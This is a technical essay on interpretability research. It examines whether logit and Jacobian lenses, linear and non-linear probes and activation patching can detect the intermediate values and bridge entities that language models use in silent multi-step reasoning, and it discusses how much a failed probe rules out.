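*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains a clear example of a silent calculation with no filler. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly. They applied the Jacobian lens to the last token and tracked the intermediate values, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, through the layers. All three began to rise in rank after the first third of the network. The value 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

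The model would not have needed 21 or 42 if it had multiplied out the brackets and added 8, 34 and 7. Their appearance in order suggests that it followed the expression as written. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports that activation patching, which copies hidden states between runs, found the values to matter at the same depths. The patching result is important because swapping number words through the lens often failed to change the model's answers. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although the model wrote neither.

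Large models can therefore represent the intermediate values of a silent calculation, so Yu's broader suggestion that ordinary models don't work through the steps is wrong as a general rule. It may still be right about Qwen2.5-72B on chains of additions and subtractions. None of these later studies tested that model on those chains, and Merin found that a smaller Qwen model can solve a two-step problem without carrying the first result forward.

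### Models that reason in vectors

Some models take extra reasoning steps without writing them out. In the CODI method, the model produces a fixed number of vectors, often six, and takes each one back as input before it answers. Training pushes its hidden state just before the answer towards the state it has after writing out the reasoning.

Informal experiments with a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B found the intermediate values in particular vectors. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and then each member recruits 2 others. The logit lens showed 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Replacing either vector with an average from problems with the same intermediate values left accuracy unchanged, but using an average from problems with different values reduced it.

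A tuned lens applied to the same problem also showed 10, which the experimenter took to be the final answer. The correct answer is 24, and 10 is the sum of the three numbers in the question. Unless the model itself answered 10, the lens did not show the model's answer.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI in a three-layer transformer. Each step of their task multiplies the current value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

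s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value is 5 (the remainder of 55) and the answer is 21. The logit lens recovered the intermediate value at all six vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and linear probes recovered it almost perfectly.

Liang and Pan took pairs of problems with the same last input but different intermediate values, and copied one vector at a time from one problem to the other. Copying the first vector produced the source problem's answer in 80% of cases. Copying the fifth did so in 0.5%, and copying the sixth never did, although the intermediate value could still be read from it.

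The later vectors seem to hold spare copies. When Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from attending to any of the vectors or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Letting it attend to only the fifth vector raised accuracy to 47%, and letting it attend to only the sixth raised it to 28%. The model can therefore make some use of the later copies, but replacing one has no effect while the earlier copies are intact.

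In chains of four or more operations, the lens and probes could reliably read only the last intermediate value, or sometimes the last two. The earlier values may be missing because the model often doesn't need them. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so most of the information in the earlier values no longer affects the answer. Multiplying by any of the 29 inputs, out of 49 possible, that share a factor with 50 merges values in this way.

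When Liang and Pan divided by 41 instead, no input could merge values, because 41 is prime, and the answer usually depended on the whole chain. In the longer chains, even the last intermediate value could no longer be read from the vectors. The model's accuracy also fell sharply, so the missing values more likely reflect a failure to learn the task than a hidden method of solving it.

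## How can a model use a variable that a linear readout does not find?

There is a good argument that linear readouts should find any variable a model uses. Suppose a model works out who Bob's mother is in layer 5 and looks up her boss in layer 12. Layer 12 receives only hidden states, so the result from layer 5 must be in one of them. Many phrases can refer to the mother, and the model may later need her boss, her birthday or her employer. Using a different code for her between each pair of computations would require a great many codes, so it is more efficient for many parts of the network to write and read one shared direction. Because the model may also need to name her, that direction should resemble the one that makes it write her name. A probe could then learn the direction, and the logit lens could translate it into a word.

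Saurez and colleagues prove part of this argument. They show that any feature that attention or the unembedding matrix reads linearly must lie in the same subspace in every context. But their definition of a feature already requires that a linear reading can recover it, so the theorem can't rule out features that a linear reading misses. The theorem also doesn't cover the MLPs, which apply a non-linear function to what they read. In their modular-division experiment, the output stage was non-linear, and the linear probe succeeded only in runs where the model had arranged the numbers in a circle.

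The argument can fail at each step. The hidden states may represent the mother in a non-linear form or split the information across several positions. The direction that represents her may be read by only one component and have no relation to her name. The model may form and use the representation inside a single layer, between the points where researchers record hidden states. Or it may identify the boss without representing the mother at all.

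### Four points that no line can sort

The simplest non-linear code uses two coordinates of a hidden state to store one yes-or-no value:

| Value | Hidden states | Product of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | −1 |

A linear probe gives each state the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To sort all four states correctly, it must give both states for 1 a positive score and both states for 0 a negative one. The two states in each row are opposites, so their weighted terms cancel and their scores add up to 2b. No linear probe can sort all four correctly, because 2b would have to be positive for one row and negative for the other.

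A line can still classify three of the four states correctly, but logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, doesn't find such a line. When the four states are equally common, its loss is lowest with every weight at zero. It then gives each state a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing. A probe built from the average state for each value also fails, because both averages are (0, 0). Multiplying the two coordinates, however, gives the value directly.

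An MLP can read it with two neurons. Many MLPs use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|

The sum is 0 when the value is 0 and 2 when the value is 1. If the MLP writes this sum into the hidden state, a linear probe on the next layer will find the value. A researcher who checks every layer may therefore find a value that a linear probe could not read one layer earlier.

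The same four states would also occur in a model that stored two unrelated facts, one per coordinate, and never compared them. A probe that can multiply the coordinates would succeed there too, because it would make the comparison itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes, however, that some real structure needs more than a linear readout. For example, probes for sentence grammar already use a quadratic geometry, which involves products of coordinates.

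A researcher can distinguish the two cases by replacing (1, 1) with (−1, −1), which also stands for 0, and letting the model continue. If later layers use only the combined value, the output should not change. If they use the two facts separately, it may well change.

### The colours on an Othello board

The best-known dispute about non-linear codes turned out to involve this puzzle. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small GPT model to continue transcripts of the board game Othello with legal moves. The transcripts list only moves, so the researchers used probes to test whether the model kept track of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that they trained 64 non-linear probes, each of which labelled one square as black, white or empty. These probes were accurate but linear ones did poorly, so the model seemed to represent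 the board non-linearly.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes read the board accurately, and adding vectors to the hidden states changed the model's moves as predicted. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes had scored 62% to 75% at telling black from white but reached 99% on "mine" and "yours" at the fourth layer.

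The colour of a piece depends on whether it is "mine" or "yours" and on whose turn it is. If "mine" is 1 and "yours" is −1, and Black's turn is 1 and White's turn is −1, the product is 1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one. Colour therefore depends on these two facts in the same way that the value in the table depends on its two coordinates. The non-linear probes could have read colour by combining two facts that the model stored linearly.

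Othello is therefore no longer an example of a non-linear code, but it still shows that a probe can fail on a model that has the relevant information. The probe failed because the researchers had labelled the board by colour, while the model tracked ownership. A probe could likewise miss an intermediate step. For example, a probe for the 21 in (4 + 17) * 2 would do badly on a model that multiplied first and stored 8 and 34 instead.

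### Weekdays in a circle

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses corresponds to a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some features do. There is ample evidence for the weak form, but that evidence is little help in predicting whether a particular untested variable corresponds to a linear direction.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) is often cited as a counterexample to the strong form. It reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months. A circle needs two dimensions, so a weekday is not a position along a single direction.

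A linear probe can identify the day of the week when a model represents the days as points on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and the probe's row of weights for each day is that day's point on the circle, the correct day scores 1, its neighbours score cos(51.4°) = 0.62, and the other days score less, so the probe gets every day right. A linear regression that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 would fit poorly, because Sunday is next to Monday on the circle but at the other end of the numbering.

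In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question whether the circle is continuous. They moved Llama 3.1 8B's state for a weekday around the circle at layer 2, and the model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved the state by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the weekday's state along the circle made almost no difference, but moving it in another direction shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

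The earlier paper had concluded that the circle represents time as continuous. Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence against this, because they tested how the model uses the positions between days. Those positions don't appear to affect its predictions, and ordinary text doesn't appear to produce states there. A readout that assumes a smooth circle could therefore output "late on Wednesday" for a state that doesn't have that meaning in the model. This error is the opposite of missing a variable, and it happens because a fitted curve assigns values to points that the model doesn't use.

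### Tokens stored like the digits of a number

A clearer case of non-linear storage comes from recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a single running state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. The smallest networks stored the symbols at different scales within the same dimensions.

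The number 352 illustrates roughly how this works. A single threshold is enough to determine whether the first digit is at least 3, but not whether the last digit is 2, because the last digit repeatedly cycles from 0 to 9 as the number rises. To read the last digit, one has to subtract the 300 and then the 50. The researchers call their version an onion because reading a deep layer requires peeling off the ones above it.

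To test this explanation, they altered the part of the state that should represent a symbol and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. They tried a separate linear subspace for each symbol, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the onion code.

| Assumed code | 64 dimensions | 256 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one symbol at a time | 0% | 18% | 100% |
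| Linear, pairs of symbols | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Onion | 87% | 91% | 94% |

The networks with 64 dimensions repeated 97% of sequences perfectly, so they must have used information that the linear methods could not locate. The linear methods worked in larger networks. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network stores each symbol in its own subspace when it has enough dimensions.

That makes it hard to say what to expect of language models, whose hidden states have thousands of dimensions but must also store far more than nine symbols. The experiment used recurrent networks, not transformers, and a recurrent network has a particular use for the onion because it needs the symbols one at a time and in order. The experiment proves that training can produce such a code, but not that language models ever store bridge entities this way.

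### A value divided between positions

Suppose a line of text contains words of 5, 3, 7 and 4 letters. A model could store each length at its own word and add them up only when it needs the total. Until then, no single hidden state contains the total, 19, so a probe that reads one position at a time can't find it. A linear probe that reads all four positions together could find it, because the total is a weighted sum of the values at those positions. If the model had to check whether two yes-or-no values at different positions match, as in the four-point example, even a linear probe that reads both positions would fail to find the result.

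Merin's experiments with two-step sums resemble this case, because the digits remained important at their own positions until late in the network. But a probe that finds 19 in four combined states has the same weakness as the probe that multiplies, because it may be doing an addition that the model never does.

A model can also store several intermediate values at different positions, with each one intact. Ye and colleagues extended their experiment to questions with three hops. They tracked the first bridge entity at the first relation after layer 5, and the second bridge entity at the second relation after layer 6. A researcher who checked only the first relation would miss the second entity, but could find it by checking more positions.

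### A count with only one use

The argument for a shared direction assumes that many parts of the model need the variable. If only one part writes it and only one part reads it, they can use any direction. A lens is then likely to miss it. The Jacobian lens averages a state's effects over many texts, and a direction that only one specialised part reads may have no consistent effect on any word. A trained probe doesn't have this problem if the researcher knows which variable to label.

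An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* may be an example. Gurnee and colleagues gave a Claude model short passages with line breaks at a regular width and tested it on three tasks. The first was to continue the passage, which required the model to break lines at about the right column. The second was to state how many characters a line contained, and the third was to give the first letter of that number's name.

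| Task | Numbers in the J-lens readout | Answer | Answer after swapping the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line break at about the right column | Unchanged |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

These results are for one passage, but the pattern was similar across all eleven. The model kept to the line width without any visible count, and the count appeared when the model had to report or reason about it.

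The main finding is that the lens showed no numbers while the model was keeping track of length in some way. The swap also failed to move the line break, but this may add little evidence. A swap exchanges the strengths of two directions, so it changes almost nothing if the state contains almost nothing along either.

The model may not have been using the count itself. Whether to start a new line depends on the space remaining and the length of the next word. The model could track the space remaining and never form "46" until someone asks for the count. The missing count would then be similar to the missing colours in Othello. In any case, the result is a limit of the J-lens, not of linear readouts in general. Gurnee and colleagues mention a line's length in characters among the things hidden states are known to represent, so a trained probe might well find it.

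In a companion experiment, the readout found a variable that only two of three tasks depended on. The model read passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. It must have had other information about the language that the swap did not change.

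### Two explanations for the failed number swaps

Gurnee and colleagues had poor results when they swapped number words. This may be because the model calculates with small whole numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number words.

Either way, the model's hidden states would encode the numbers along directions that the lens lacks, so a trained probe could find them. The line-width experiment limits both explanations, because it shows that the J-lens directions for numbers matter in some tasks, even though they have little effect in others. When the model had to report the count, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties reliably changed its answer.

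Probes for bridge entities give more direct evidence of how much the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues made a probe for each entity by averaging hidden states from prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracting the average over all entities. They split each probe's direction into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

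They then swapped one entity for another along each part, using 90 two-hop prompts. Swapping along the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also held the J-space part at its original value, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. For these questions at least, bridge entities therefore affect the answer mainly through the J-space part rather than through private directions, even though most of what a probe could read lay outside the J-space.

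### A value that never leaves its layer

Researchers usually record hidden states after each layer, but a layer has two parts, and the MLP can use what attention has just brought in. Suppose attention carries information about Bob to a new position and converts it on the way into a vector m for his mother. The state between the two parts is h + m. The MLP reads that state, looks up the mother's boss, and adds a vector o for the boss. If it also subtracts m, the state after the layer is

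h + m + (o − m) = h + o

The model represented the mother for only half a layer, so no recorded hidden state contains that representation. A researcher could find it by recording the state between attention and the MLP. If the model represented the mother only in the activity of neurons inside the MLP, the researcher would have to record that activity as well.

This example depends on the subtraction, because layers add to a running sum and anything attention writes stays there unless something cancels it. Erasing the mother would do little for the model, except perhaps make room or prevent it from naming her by mistake. A chain of four or five hops also can't fit inside one layer, so at least some of its intermediate steps should pass through recorded states. We can't conclude that models rely on a hidden half-layer step just because the architecture allows one.

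### Two cues that add up to the answer

A model might also get a two-hop question right with no intermediate entity at all. Suppose that "Machu Picchu" adds 2 points to the scores of several words associated with the place, and "primary language" adds 2 points to the scores of languages:

| Word | From "Machu Picchu" | From "primary language" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Lima | 2 | 0 | 2 |
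| Inca | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| French | 0 | 2 | 2 |

"Spanish" gets the highest score without the model first identifying Peru and then looking up its language. The first column doesn't retrieve a fact about Peru, and it would fail for a country whose language was not already associated with its landmarks. It does favour Peruvian things, so one could call it a faint representation of Peru.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found a pattern consistent with this in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* They applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on two-step tasks, counting only questions where the model got both steps and the combination right. When the task was to give the Spanish word for a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared clearly in the middle of the computation, but the director did not appear at all when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. Most examples were close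 to one of these extremes.

They then tested whether a fixed shift could take the model from question to answer. For each task, they looked for one vector v such that

vector for the answer ≈ vector for the input + v

They fitted v on 100 examples and measured how well it predicted the rest. Tasks with a better fit showed less sign of an intermediate step. Differences in fit accounted for 65% of the variation in this between tasks, and the relationship was about as strong on average in the other models they tested.

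This is a correlation between tasks, so it doesn't prove that the model uses the shift. Birth years are also easy to fit, because most directors in such a collection were born within the same few decades and the researchers judged the fit only on the first token of the year. Still, when the lens doesn't find the director, the lens alone is less likely to be at fault, since Patchscopes gave similar results and the researchers also tested the intermediates by intervention.

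The explanation can't apply everywhere. Johnston and colleagues assigned the relations between their fictional people at random, so there was no regular shift from a person to that person's mother's boss, and the models that composed these relations needed some other method.

### A readable form that the model abandoned

Ye and colleagues concluded that being able to decode the bridge entity does not explain when a model starts to reason. The evidence is strong for facts that the model had practised in two-hop questions, because the logit lens could already decode their bridge entities during the memorising phase.

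For facts that the model had seen only on their own (unpractised facts), decodability rose along with reasoning, although it was high well before the model could use them. The lens found the bridge entity 68% of the time in the memorising phase, 81% once the model could combine practised facts, and almost 100% once it could also use unpractised facts as the first hop. Ye and colleagues report no significant gap between practised and unpractised facts in the middle phase. That is true for a second method, in which they inserted the state into another question and let the remaining layers process it (99.9% against 98.6%), but the gap was more than 17 percentage points when they applied the lens directly.

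Another of their experiments came closer to producing a variable that the model uses but a linear readout does not find. They trained a model on two-hop questions without the single facts behind them. For example, it might see the question about Bob's mother's boss but never one that asks only for Bob's mother. It did see other single facts with the same set of people as answers, so training favored learning to name people at that point in a question.

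The hidden state at "mother" is the same whether or not the question continues, so if the model represented the mother in a form it could output, it should have been able to answer the missing single-fact questions. Early in training, it answered some of them. It later lost this ability, while its accuracy on new two-hop questions kept rising. The model had apparently switched to a representation of the mother that it could use for the second hop but could not output directly.

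The test relied on the model's own later layers to turn the state into a name. Ye and colleagues did not train a probe on the state, and a probe with the right labels might still have identified the mother from it. The result also depended on the training data. When they left out only some of the single facts and kept others that led to the same people, the model could still name the person each omitted fact led to. Ordinary text mentions most entities directly and often, which should help keep them readable.

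### Vectors that change answers without naming them

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports the most direct mismatch between what readouts find and what affects a model's output. The experiments used function vectors. To make one for the task of naming capitals, Nadaf averaged the hidden states at the end of prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without them. Adding this vector to the model's state on a new prompt often made the model perform the task.

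Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, or 72 combinations. In ten of them, adding the vector produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, but the logit lens put the right answer in its top ten no more than 10% of the time at any layer. A non-linear probe then found the answer in five of the ten. The other five are the cases that no tested readout could decode:

| Model and task | Correct after adding the vector | Logit lens | Non-linear probe | Same probe, shuffled labels |
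|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first letter | 46% | 0% | 33% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, colour of an object | 48% | 2% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, colour of an object | 90% | 6% | 88% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, colour of an object | 88% | 7% | 88% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, synonym | 44% | 9% | 5% | 4% |

To count as a success, the probe had to beat its shuffled control by five percentage points. Three of the five cases are about colours, and the task uses only about eight colours. Any probe that learns to list common colours will nearly always include the right one in its top ten, so the control also scores high and is hard to beat by much. For Mistral, even a perfect probe would have failed the test, because the control was within five points of 100%. Counting only the probe's first choice would have been more informative.

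The probe also did poorly on tasks where the answer was clearly present. For Gemma's base model, the logit lens found the right capital 93% of the time and the probe 0%. This is probably because each task had fewer than 100 items and Nadaf tested the probe on new ones, whose answers had often never appeared as training labels. More flexible probes don't always do better, either. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a non-linear probe did worse than logistic regression on simple word-count vectors.

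Nadaf describes the five cases that the non-linear probe solved as non-linear codes, but this is not established because Nadaf did not test a trained linear probe. For example, the non-linear probe found the first letter of a word in Gemma Instruct 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the logit lens. The letter may have a linear direction that differs from the one the model uses to write it.

The readouts in the table come from runs without the added vector. If the model isn't performing the task in those runs, there may be no answer to find. When Nadaf applied the logit lens after adding the vector, the right colour appeared in Mistral Instruct's readout about 92% of the time, and its readings for synonyms also improved greatly. But in Llama and Gemma, the readings for the undecoded tasks hardly changed.

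Part of that remaining gap may come from the scoring. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so it should show any answer the model is about to write. But Nadaf counted the model's answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. In the first-letter task, a reply that just repeated "apple" could have counted as correct because it contains an "a".

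Even if the five cases withstand these objections, they don't involve a hidden intermediate like Bob's mother. Most of the tasks have one step, and within each task the same vector works for every input. The vector for capitals can't contain "Paris", because it also has to produce "Tokyo" when the country is Japan. Nadaf similarly concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation, not its answers. When he applied the unembedding matrix to the vectors themselves, correct answers made up less than 4% of the top 50 tokens on average in every model.

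An instruction is still a variable that the model uses, but researchers used the readouts to look for the answer, and nobody trained a probe to recognise the task. Such a probe might do very well, because a function vector is the difference between two averages, and researchers make the simplest kind of linear probe the same way.

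## What does a probe's success or failure show about the model?

A probe might well recognise the task from one of Nadaf's function vectors, but a correct reading shows only that the information is there. Researchers usually want to know whether the model uses it to produce its answer. Barez and colleagues say that the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, and that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from it. A probe may also fail to find information that the model does use.

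### Most of what a probe reads can be idle

The bridge-entity probes in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* give the best measurement of the gap between the information a probe can decode and the information the model uses. The J-space part of each probe's direction accounted for only 10% to 15% of its variance, but swapping entities along that part changed the answer about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors for the two words (61% against 60%). Swapping along only the rest of the direction had little effect.

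A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, because the probe may rely on any direction that separates the labels, even one that later layers don't use. If a hidden state lost the small part that the model relies on and kept the rest, a probe trained to predict a country would probably still predict the right one.

The two parts differed more in a simpler task, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues made a vector for each concept from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by its name, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. With all changes scaled to the same size, swapping along this part brought the replacement concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with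 5% for the remainder. This is less surprising than the two-hop result, since the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output.

Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. In the Spanish-passage test, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers about the language, but it still continued the text in Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the passage. Yet across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often regardless of the task.

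The readouts alone gave no way to tell these tasks apart. The swap directly changed only the states at the question's tokens, so the model could still draw on the states at the passage's own words. The swap therefore does not show that the model ignored the language when it continued the text.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content by deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and on finding an answer in a given text barely declined. Performance on maths word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. A J-lens reading is therefore more likely to show something the model needs for a two-hop question answered without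 written reasoning than for a sentiment judgement.

### The right word in the state and the wrong word in the answer

A probe can also identify the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small open models prompts that set KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", and KEY2 to another, such as "banana", with long stretches of filler after each. The models then had to give the word for KEY1. With 256 filler tokens in each stretch, Qwen2.5-3B usually answered wrongly. On trials where it gave a wrong word from the candidate list, a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state identified the correct word 73.9% of the time. A random guess among the roughly 50 candidates would be correct about 2% of the time.

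Karim and colleagues describe the right word as present but not used. If V is the right word, H the hidden state and Y the model's choice, they define

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

where I is Shannon's mutual information. The ratio can't exceed one, because the model computes Y from H. If a probe's output carries more information about V than the model's choice does, the choice must have left some of the available information out.

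The 2% baseline makes the probe look better than it is. Only two of the candidate words appear as values in each prompt, so a probe that detected both and picked one at random would be right half the time. The question in the prompt template is also about the first key, so a probe could do well by finding the earlier word, even if the model had not computed which word the question was about.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use the stricter baseline, one divided by the number of words in the prompt. They also point out that on a set of errors the model's accuracy is zero by construction, so a probe can easily beat it. And they give a counterexample to the idea that such a probe shows where the model lost the information. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability, and a model produces these scores:

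| Right answer | Hidden state | Score for A | Score for B | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −2 | A |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | A |

The model always chooses A, so it is wrong whenever the answer is B. A probe on the hidden state gives the right answer in all of those cases, but so does checking the model's score for B, which is −1 when B is right and −2 when it isn't. Routing efficiency is zero here, although all the information reached the scores and was lost only when the model picked the answer with the higher score.

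To find out whether information disappears before the scores, one can train one decoder on the hidden state and another on the scores. The best possible decoder of each would give the exact amount lost:

I(V; H | S) = H(V | S) − H(V | H)

Here S is the list of scores, and each term on the right is the lowest average loss that a decoder can reach. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this on 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, an open model, and found a difference of −0.007, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162. However, the test could hardly have detected a difference, because both decoders performed close to chance. The state decoder was right 14% of the time and the score decoder 18%, while picking one of the six words in each prompt at random would be right 17% of the time.

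In another of their tests, on 272 errors from the same checkpoint, a probe at a selected layer identified the right word 225 times. The comparison with the scores had to use the final hidden state, and it changed the prompt wording between training and testing. Either difference could explain why a variable that was easy to read in one test was almost unreadable in the other.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also corrected errors by steering. When the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the hidden state away from the model's word and towards the probe's. This fixed 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random push of the same size, and raised accuracy over all 400 trials from 32% to 75%. The probe had therefore found a direction that the later layers respond to, unlike the probe direction whose removal corrected nothing in Minerva-7B. But the push was half as long as the hidden state, and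 a change that large can override the model's usual computation, so the repair doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

Karim and colleagues found that repeating the correct pairing near the question worked even better. With 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct out of 400. The remedy is useful in practice, but it gives the model the information a second time, so it can't show that the first copy was still available.

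### Predicting a wrong answer without finding the mistake

A probe can succeed at a broad question and fail at the more specific one that matters. In October 2026, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested probes on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as they reasoned in writing about hard maths problems. For each wrong solution, the researchers had the model continue several times from various points, to see whether it could still reach the right answer. They sorted the failures into three types:

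- the model almost never reached the answer, even when it started again from the problem alone
- the answer was within reach until a particular step, and out of reach from then on
- the answer stayed within reach to the end, so another attempt might have succeeded

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that saw only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance to credit a probe with using the hidden states only if it beat the best alternative by 0.05, and this one did not. Adding the probe's score to the text features did improve predictions, so it probably contributed something, but most of its success required no access to the hidden states.

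The probe also overrated some wrong solutions more often than others. In the larger model, it gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the solutions that a single step had ruined, and to 47% of those where another attempt might have worked. A second probe on the same hidden states ranked the two types the other way round. The AUROC for using higher scores to tell ruined solutions from recoverable ones was 0.76 for the first probe and 0.40 for the second. The probes differed in their labels and in several other ways, so the ranking may depend more on how the researchers trained them than on the model. The first probe's scores therefore don't establish that the model itself is more confident after a fatal mistake.

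Probes were worse still at finding the step that ruined a solution. The researchers compared them with a rule that uses only the solution's length and picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. This rule does fairly well because the ruinous steps tend to come late. In the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step never beat the rule in ten runs, although an average of five such probes beat it in one of two versions.

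Subhnil and colleagues don't conclude that the hidden states lack this information. For about half of the solutions, the state they saved for the last step came from an earlier step. Their labels were also noisy, because they used only 4 to 16 continuations at each point to judge whether the model could still reach the answer. Repeating the sampling would change some labels, so no probe could match them perfectly. The average of five probes also suggests that the hidden states contained some information beyond length.

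### How much a failed probe rules out

What Subhnil and colleagues' result excludes is narrow, as it is for any failed probe. It shows that a certain kind of probe, trained on a certain number of examples at certain layers and positions, did not recover the variable on prompts like those in the test. Whether this is good evidence that the model lacks the variable depends on how likely the probe was to find it:

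odds after = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The odds here are the odds that the model represents the variable, d is the chance that the probe succeeds if it does, and f is the chance that the probe appears to succeed if it doesn't. Suppose the odds start even and f is 5%. If d is 95%, a failure lowers the probability that the model represents the variable from 50% to 5%. If d is 20%, a failure lowers it only to 46%.

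Researchers who report that a probe found nothing rarely estimate d. They can do so by planting a variable that the probe should find. For bridge entities, they could assign each person a random direction and add a little of it to every saved hidden state from prompts where that person is the bridge entity. They would then retrain the probe and repeat this with ever weaker signals until it failed. For Johnston and colleagues' probes, this would have shown how strong a trace of Bob's mother had to be for the probes to detect it.

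Most of the work is retraining the probe at each strength. The estimate applies only to the kind of code the researchers planted, so a probe that finds a planted direction could still miss a non-linear code. An easier version uses a variable that is surely in the state already. For example, Yu's probes could read the number given in the prompt from the same position where they missed the intermediate values.

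Other checks deal with particular ways in which a probe can go wrong:

| Check | What it adds | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| All layers and positions | Covers variables stored in an unexpected place | Hundreds of probes, some of which will seem to succeed by chance |
| Split by entity | Prevents memorised names from passing as a reading | Leaves fewer examples, and can't separate people who are themselves the labels |
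| Control task with random labels | Shows whether the probe can learn labels from these states at all | Works only if items recur in the test set |
| Non-linear probe | Covers codes that a linear probe can't read | Needs more data and may compute the variable itself |
| Lens | Has no weights fitted to the labels, so it can't overfit them | Shows mostly single tokens and misses directions unrelated to words |
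| Causal intervention | Tests whether the model uses the state, whatever the code | Needs carefully matched prompts and can fail if the model has spare copies |
| Tests of generalisation or capacity | Give evidence of the computation without reading any state | Usually require control over training, and don't show where the step happens |

Searching every layer and position also makes it more likely that some probe will appear to succeed by luck. A 32-layer model with a 12-token prompt has 384 combinations of layer and position. If the probe at each one has a 5% chance of a lucky success, about 19 will appear to succeed. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best layer and position on one set of examples and reporting the score on another. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their own earlier plots because they had chosen the best layer by its accuracy on the test set.

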